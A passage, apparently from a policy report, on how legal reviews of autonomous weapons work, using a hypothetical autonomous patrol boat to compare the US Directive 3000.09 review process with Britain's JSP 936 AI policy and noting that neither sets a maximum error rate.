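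The law sets no acceptable error rate. Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify their targets and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A reviewer can approve an autonomous boat for only some situations, such as a declared combat zone with no fishing fleet. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it.

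The counter-drone memorandum called for legal reviews within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. Lawyers can work that fast if testers have already measured what the review needs. If the tests included no fishing boats, for example, ten days is too short to arrange new trials, and the lawyers would have to refuse approval, restrict the weapon's use or rely on a guess.

### Britain's JSP 936

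Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936), in November 2024. The policy applies to AI throughout British defense, including office software, so it would cover the patrol boat even if the boat were unarmed, while Directive 3000.09 would not.

JSP 936 requires each major defense organization to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical as well as technical risks, and do more work where the possible harm is greater. British rules on defense equipment also generally require a safety case.

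The American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons than the British policy. It names the officials who must approve them, the two points at which those officials decide, and the person who can waive the review. The British policy covers many more systems but leaves more to the judgment of the organizations that use them. Neither sets a maximum error rate, so in both countries the patrol boat's 3% limit would have to be based on its mission.
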